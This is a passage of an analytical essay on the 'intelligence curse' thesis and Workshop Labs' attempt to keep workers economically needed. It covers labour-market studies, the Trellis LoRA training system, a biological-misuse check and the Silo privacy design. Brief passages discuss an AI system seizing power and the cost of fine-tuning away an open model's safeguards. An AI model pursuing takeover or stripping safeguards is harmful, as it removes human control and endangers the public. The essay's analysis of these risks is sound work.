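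Drago and Laine quote Bostrom's collar at length as a warning of where centralised safety leads, and note that PauseAI itself admits centralising AI could make a takeover more damaging. They also argue that an AI system would find it harder to seize power in a world full of other capable systems. They say this argument fails if AI can improve itself extremely fast, since the first system to do so would leave the rest behind.

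Drago and Laine want to counter misuse by strengthening society's defences, but those defences may not be ready in time. A developer can release an open-weight model in a day and can never recall it, while defences such as DNA screening take laws, budgets and years of work. Drago and Laine say private firms will find biosecurity the hardest of these problems to solve alone. Even by their own reasoning, then, it would be reckless to spread AI before building the defences.

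### What has happened to jobs

Pyramid replacement predicts that junior hiring will fall before layoffs rise, and several studies from 2025 let one check the early stages.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records through July 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare workers of different ages in jobs more and less exposed to AI. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, after adjusting for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated where people used AI to automate tasks, and there was little sign of them where AI mainly assisted workers.

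In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Seyed Mahdi Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger studied résumés and job advertisements covering about 62 million American workers. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for staff to integrate generative AI. Six quarters after the technology began to spread, junior employment at adopters was about 8% lower than at other firms, while senior employment kept growing. Most of the gap came from slower hiring rather than dismissals, as Drago and Laine had predicted.

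A Danish study points the other way. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had no significant effect on either, and the estimates ruled out average effects above 1%. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when most people used AI as a chatbot and few firms had agents. Denmark's employers may also adjust more slowly than those elsewhere, and a study of people who have jobs can miss graduates who haven't found work.

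The American results also have a weakness, because technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' adjustment removes much of this effect, but it cannot account for a downturn that hit junior programmers harder than other employees at the same firm.

AI has improved a lot since those data ended. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as design and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the work as at least equal to a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. These projects come with a written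 brief and a clear end, so they leave out much of the unwritten context that Drago and Laine expected to protect workers. But an increase this large in 13 months suggests that the protection may not last long.

The change has barely shown up in the wider labour market. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) puts American unemployment at 4.0%, with hiring stalled. Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers ordinarily lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people a month. Some companies will have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count cannot include people whom firms never hired. Goldman also estimates that data-centre construction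 employs 319,000 more people than the earlier trend would imply, which supports employment for as long as the building continues.

So the first stage of pyramid replacement has some support. Stalled hiring with low unemployment is roughly what we would expect to see in that stage, but also what we would expect in an ordinary slowdown.

### Whether anyone is investing less in people

The essays' central claim is about what states and firms are willing to spend on people, and none of these figures measures that. A government could respond to job losses by spending more on retraining and benefits, and voters, many of them worried parents, might well demand it.

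The fall in junior hiring is some evidence that firms are investing less in people. According to Drago and Laine, companies recruit graduates who know little about the business, train them at length and give them the simplest tasks, so that some can later become managers. A firm that stops hiring juniors has stopped making that investment, regardless of what it pays its senior staff. But it may only be assuming that it can hire trained people from competitors later. Such short-sightedness is common and wouldn't show that the firm expects to manage without people.

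There is hardly any evidence yet for states. Drago and Laine's warning sign was a shift in government revenue from people's income to AI companies. In fiscal year 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of American federal revenue, and corporate income tax about 11%, according to the Congressional Budget Office. The government therefore still depends heavily on people having jobs. Drago expected the curse to begin only once AI that outperforms people at most economic activity was widely available, and a system that still fails on more than half of freelance projects has not reached that point.

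## How did the company try to keep people economically needed?

Workshop Labs started from the claim that AI companies lack good data about tacit knowledge and local information. In the interview that The Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast, Drago told the host, Gus Docker, that long-term progress in AI depends on such data. Tacit knowledge is skill that people struggle to put into words, such as a mechanic's sense that an engine sounds wrong. Local information is what people notice because of where they are, such as which supplier has started to deliver late. Drago thought AI companies could digitise much of this if they knew where to get it. He saw their rush to put AI into web browsers, and to hire experts to build training exercises for models, as attempts to find it.

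By this account, workers have data that AI companies need, and they lose their advantage by handing it over. Drago warned that people who gave a lab all their data for slightly better answers were "one button push away" from the lab selling it or using it to automate their work. He wanted workers to use that data themselves, through a model nobody else could access.

Drago's favourite example was the artist known as Nomads and Vagabonds, who illustrated the essays. The artist retrains an image model on his own work, generates hundreds of pictures and publishes very few. Drago said he could not get comparable results from the model himself. But much of the artist's taste goes into choosing which pictures to publish, and he would be needed less if a model learned to do that too.

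### Garden

Garden was supposed to do something similar for people who work with emails and documents. Workshop Labs divided the process into three steps, called plant, grow and use. Customers first add their data, and the model then learns their voice and style and the subjects they know about. After that, it brings up things they "should be thinking about" and keeps learning as new material arrives.

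Workshop Labs has not explained how Garden turned an inbox into training material. A common method is to give a model an email thread and train it to write the reply the person sent. This teaches style better than it teaches facts. A model may misstate a client's deadline that appeared only once in its training data, so assistants usually look up such details in the original documents.

In Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), an interview dated 10 September, Drago promised a product launch and technical blog posts in September and October. A copy of Garden's website was online by December, with buttons inviting visitors to get started, but it was on a debugging server. There is no sign that Garden opened to the general public before the team joined Thinking Machines Lab in April.

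### Trellis

A personal model needs a strong base model to compete with the best general assistants. The team chose Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the strongest open-weight models of the time. In March 2026, the team presented Trellis, its code for training that model.

Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model. Nearly all its layers contain 384 small networks called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. InfoQ's *Kimi's K2 Opensource Language Model Supports Dynamic Resource Availability and New Optimizer* (2025) gives a total of 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. The model therefore needs about as much calculation as a far smaller one, but it needs much more memory because the next token may go to different experts.

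The experts take up 570 GB of the model's 594 GB. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, they would need about 2,000 GB. Moonshot shrank them by quantisation, which means rounding each parameter to one of a small set of values. Each expert parameter gets four bits, enough for 16 values, and every group of 32 parameters shares a 16-bit scaling factor, which brings the average to 4.5 bits. A machine with eight Nvidia H200 processors has about 1,130 GB of memory, so the quantised model fits and leaves nearly half of the memory for training.

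However, quantisation makes training difficult. Training repeatedly changes each parameter by tiny amounts, and when a parameter has only 16 possible values, a tiny change usually gets rounded away. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids this problem by leaving the original parameters alone and training a small set of added ones. Suppose one part of the model multiplies its input x by a large table of numbers, W. LoRA keeps W fixed and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, so the output becomes Wx + BAx. If W has 7,000 rows and 7,000 columns, it holds 49 million numbers. If A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, together they hold 224,000, less than 0.5% as many. Training also has to keep several working values for every parameter it changes, so changing fewer parameters saves a lot of memory. Many customers can share one copy of the base model, with a small personal add-on for each.

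According to a summary by the blogger Tim Kellogg in *ThinkyMachines* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA works as well as changing every parameter, as long as the dataset is small. One person's files make a small dataset by the standards of AI training. Fireworks, a company that sells AI computing, recommends LoRA mainly for changing a model's behaviour and style. That makes LoRA a better fit for Garden's promise to learn a customer's voice than for its promise to remember what the customer has forgotten.

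Workshop Labs first patched Hugging Face's tools until they could train Kimi. That version processed 364 tokens a second and cost 6 to 9 times as much per token as Tinker. It also did not train the routed experts, which make up almost all of the model.

The team then switched to PrimeRL, an open training library, and added support for Kimi. Foote, writing as addiefoote8, explained that the new version initially used FSDP, which splits every layer across all the processors, so they have to collect the pieces from one another before each layer can run. For Kimi, that means moving about 9.5 GB of experts per layer, even in quantised form. The team changed to expert parallelism, in which each processor keeps its own experts and the tokens are sent to them, at only about 14 kilobytes per token per trip. Together with further improvements, this raised the speed from 125 to 6,660 tokens a second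 on a single eight-processor machine.

A customer who has written 20 emails of 150 words every working day for ten years has produced roughly ten million tokens. One training pass through them would take 22 hours at the original speed and 25 minutes at the final one. At the faster speed, a company could afford to retrain each customer's model regularly.

Drago advertised Trellis as "50x faster" than existing open training code. The baseline was almost certainly the team's own first version in PrimeRL, since Trellis's 6,660 tokens a second is 53 times that version's 125. Trellis was only 18 times faster than the Hugging Face version, although it also trained the routed experts, which the Hugging Face version did not. A general claim to be 50 times faster than open-source code is misleading, because another team might have started with code that ran faster than 125 tokens a second.

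The claim to be cheaper than Tinker is better supported. If the Hugging Face run used the same kind of machine, being 18 times faster would put Trellis's cost per token at between a third and a half of Tinker's price. But Tinker's price also has to cover support, idle machines and a profit, while the Trellis figure includes only the cost of running it.

Other teams were also making large open-weight models easier to train. Nvidia's open training library, NeMo Automodel, has a recipe for training the related Kimi K2.5 on 32 machines with eight processors each. Prime Intellect, which makes PrimeRL, later trained the large model GLM-5 to do software tasks on 28 machines, and said its improvements would also work for Kimi models. Using one machine looks impressive next to these jobs, although they are not directly comparable with a small LoRA run. By July 2026 Fireworks was selling LoRA training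 for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, so customers no longer needed Workshop Labs' code for this kind of training.

### The check for biological misuse

Workshop Labs seems to have released neither the code it promised nor the result of the safety check that was to come first. The team joined Thinking Machines Lab a few weeks later, which may be the reason, but nobody involved has said so.

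Drago expected the check to find little danger, and the arithmetic supports him for small training runs. Someone trying to remove a model's safeguards might need a million tokens of examples. At the old speed of 125 tokens a second, that takes a little over two hours on one rented machine, so a faster program hardly matters. But teaching a model a large body of specialist biology might take a billion tokens, which would need three months at the old speed and less than two days at the new one. The risk then depends on whether a public library of papers contains anything that makes the model dangerous, and whether LoRA can teach it that much material.

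In the interview, Drago put more hope in making the models themselves resistant to tampering. He cited work by the researcher Kyle O'Brien, in which developers remove dangerous biological information from the training data before a model's initial training. The resulting models were somewhat resistant to later attempts to add it back. Drago said that ideally a model would stop working if someone tried to do so. This approach could make future open-weight models safer to release, but it wouldn't affect models people have already downloaded.

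### Silo

Docker pointed out that OpenAI had also set out to put AI in everyone's hands, and asked how Workshop Labs would avoid drifting from its mission. Drago replied that Workshop Labs was a public benefit corporation with a legal duty to enhance economic opportunity, which he described as a mission "not to automate people". His statement is the only evidence found for the company's legal form. He also said the company hired people who believed in the mission. But he did not want customers to rely on either safeguard, and wanted to make it impossible for the company to misuse their data.

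Silo was the system for doing that, and Workshop Labs built it with Tinfoil, a company that specialises in private AI computing. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents the machine's operator is not able to read. A customer's inbox would go through it as follows:

1. The customer's device encrypts the files with a key that only the customer holds. Workshop Labs can store the encrypted files but cannot read them.
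2. Before sharing the key, the device asks the server to prove what program it is running. The hardware computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code, and signs it with a key that the chipmaker built in. This is called remote attestation.
3. The device checks the signature and looks for the hash in a public log. If Workshop Labs had secretly added a line that copied emails, the hash would not match, and the device would refuse to continue.
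4. If everything matches, the device sends the key through an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. The program there decrypts the files, trains the model and encrypts the new weights before storing them.
5. The device repeats the check whenever the customer wants to use the model, so that the TEE can unlock the weights and answer.

Workshop Labs extrapolated from five short runs to estimate that this protection would add 11 minutes, or about 9%, to a two-hour training run. Some of the delay comes from starting up the protected environment, and some from encrypting data as it moves between processors. Short runs can give a misleading estimate of how much of the delay grows with the length of the job. Even twice the delay would be small compared with the benefit of keeping ten years of email private.

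The log shows that every customer gets the same published program, but someone still has to read that program to find out whether it leaks. Workshop Labs said an independent audit was pending, but no audit report has been found since.

Customers would also have to trust the chipmakers, whose keys make the signatures believable, and GitHub, the code-hosting service that the record linking the source code to its hash depends on. Workshop Labs also acknowledged the risk of side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as how long a calculation takes or which parts of memory it uses, and physical attacks, in which someone with access to the machine tampers with the hardware. A spy agency might manage either. An ordinary customer has more reason to worry that the provider will change its policy or get a new owner, and Silo protects much better against those risks. A buyer could take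 over the servers and still be unable to read the files, but could publish a new program and ask customers to approve it, and few would inspect the code before agreeing.

### Whether employers would still want the person

Even with perfect privacy, an employer could still choose a general AI system over a worker. In an example with invented numbers, a general agent does $90,000 worth of work a year and costs $10,000, so the firm gains $80,000. A worker with a personal model produces $150,000 worth of work, so the firm would gain more by hiring the worker at any wage below $70,000. If the agent improves and does $130,000 worth of work at the same cost, that limit falls to $30,000, although the worker is as productive as before. The agent would keep learning from everyone else's files even if Silo prevented it from learning from that worker's.

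Drago agreed that privacy would not be enough. "People don't make decisions like that," he said of the idea that customers would accept worse tools because they were private. He wanted personal models to do a customer's existing work better than any off-the-shelf model, with privacy as an added benefit. He compared this to Apple, whose customers mostly buy its phones for other reasons and get the privacy too. Workshop Labs published speed and cost figures for its training system, but no test comparing a worker who used Garden with one who used a good general assistant, so its main commercial claim remains untested.

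Docker also asked about people who want to sell their expertise. A poorly paid doctoral student in mathematics might get hundreds of dollars for each proof written out for an AI company. Drago doubted that the labs would pay everyone on Earth a few hundred dollars, but they would not need to. If 10,000 people have similar jobs, a few hundred of them may be able to teach a model enough to compete with all 10,000. Those who refuse to sell will lose much of their advantage anyway, so each has a reason to sell before the others do. A private model can therefore protect only what is unique to one person.

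When Docker suggested that bosses and workers would fight over this knowledge, Drago called it "one of the tensions" and turned to small businesses. About half of Americans work for small and medium-sized firms, he said, where most people do something the firm could not easily do without. He hoped personal models would make such businesses as efficient as large ones and lead people to start many more. The case for the product is most convincing here, because a self-employed accountant, for example, owns the client files, keeps the income and has no boss who can demand the model. A junior analyst at a large bank has none of these advantages, and under pyramid replacement, that analyst's job is among the first to go.

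An employer might not even need to demand the model, because it usually has its own copies of the work emails and documents used to train it. If those files capture what makes an employee valuable, the employer can train its own version. If the important knowledge was never written down, Garden could not have learned it from the same files either. Personal notes, experience from earlier jobs and the corrections people make to AI drafts could give the employee's version an advantage. But once the employee uses it at work, the employer sees the finished results and can train another model to imitate them, even if the weights of the employee's model are encrypted. Large employers can also forbid staff to upload company documents to an outside service, or make access to the personal model a condition of the job.

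People might also stay necessary without personal models. In Every's *Transcript* of the episode "We Automated Everything With AI and Tripled Our Headcount", staff of the media and software company say that general AI tools let non-experts produce a lot of work that is nearly right, which experts then have to fix. This supports Drago's view that judgement is still scarce, but the experts are using the same general tools as everyone else. The argument also depends on the tools continuing to make mistakes that experts can catch.

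Thinking Machines Lab has since tested demand for customised AI among a different group of buyers, businesses. In July 2026, three months after Drago and Laine's team joined, it released its first model, Inkling. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the lab is betting that businesses want AI they can adapt, rather than AI rented from a few leading labs, and it acknowledges that Inkling is not the strongest model available. If the lab is right, that will support Drago's belief that a tailored model can beat a more capable general one, though in this case the employer would own the model and whatever it had learned from the staff.
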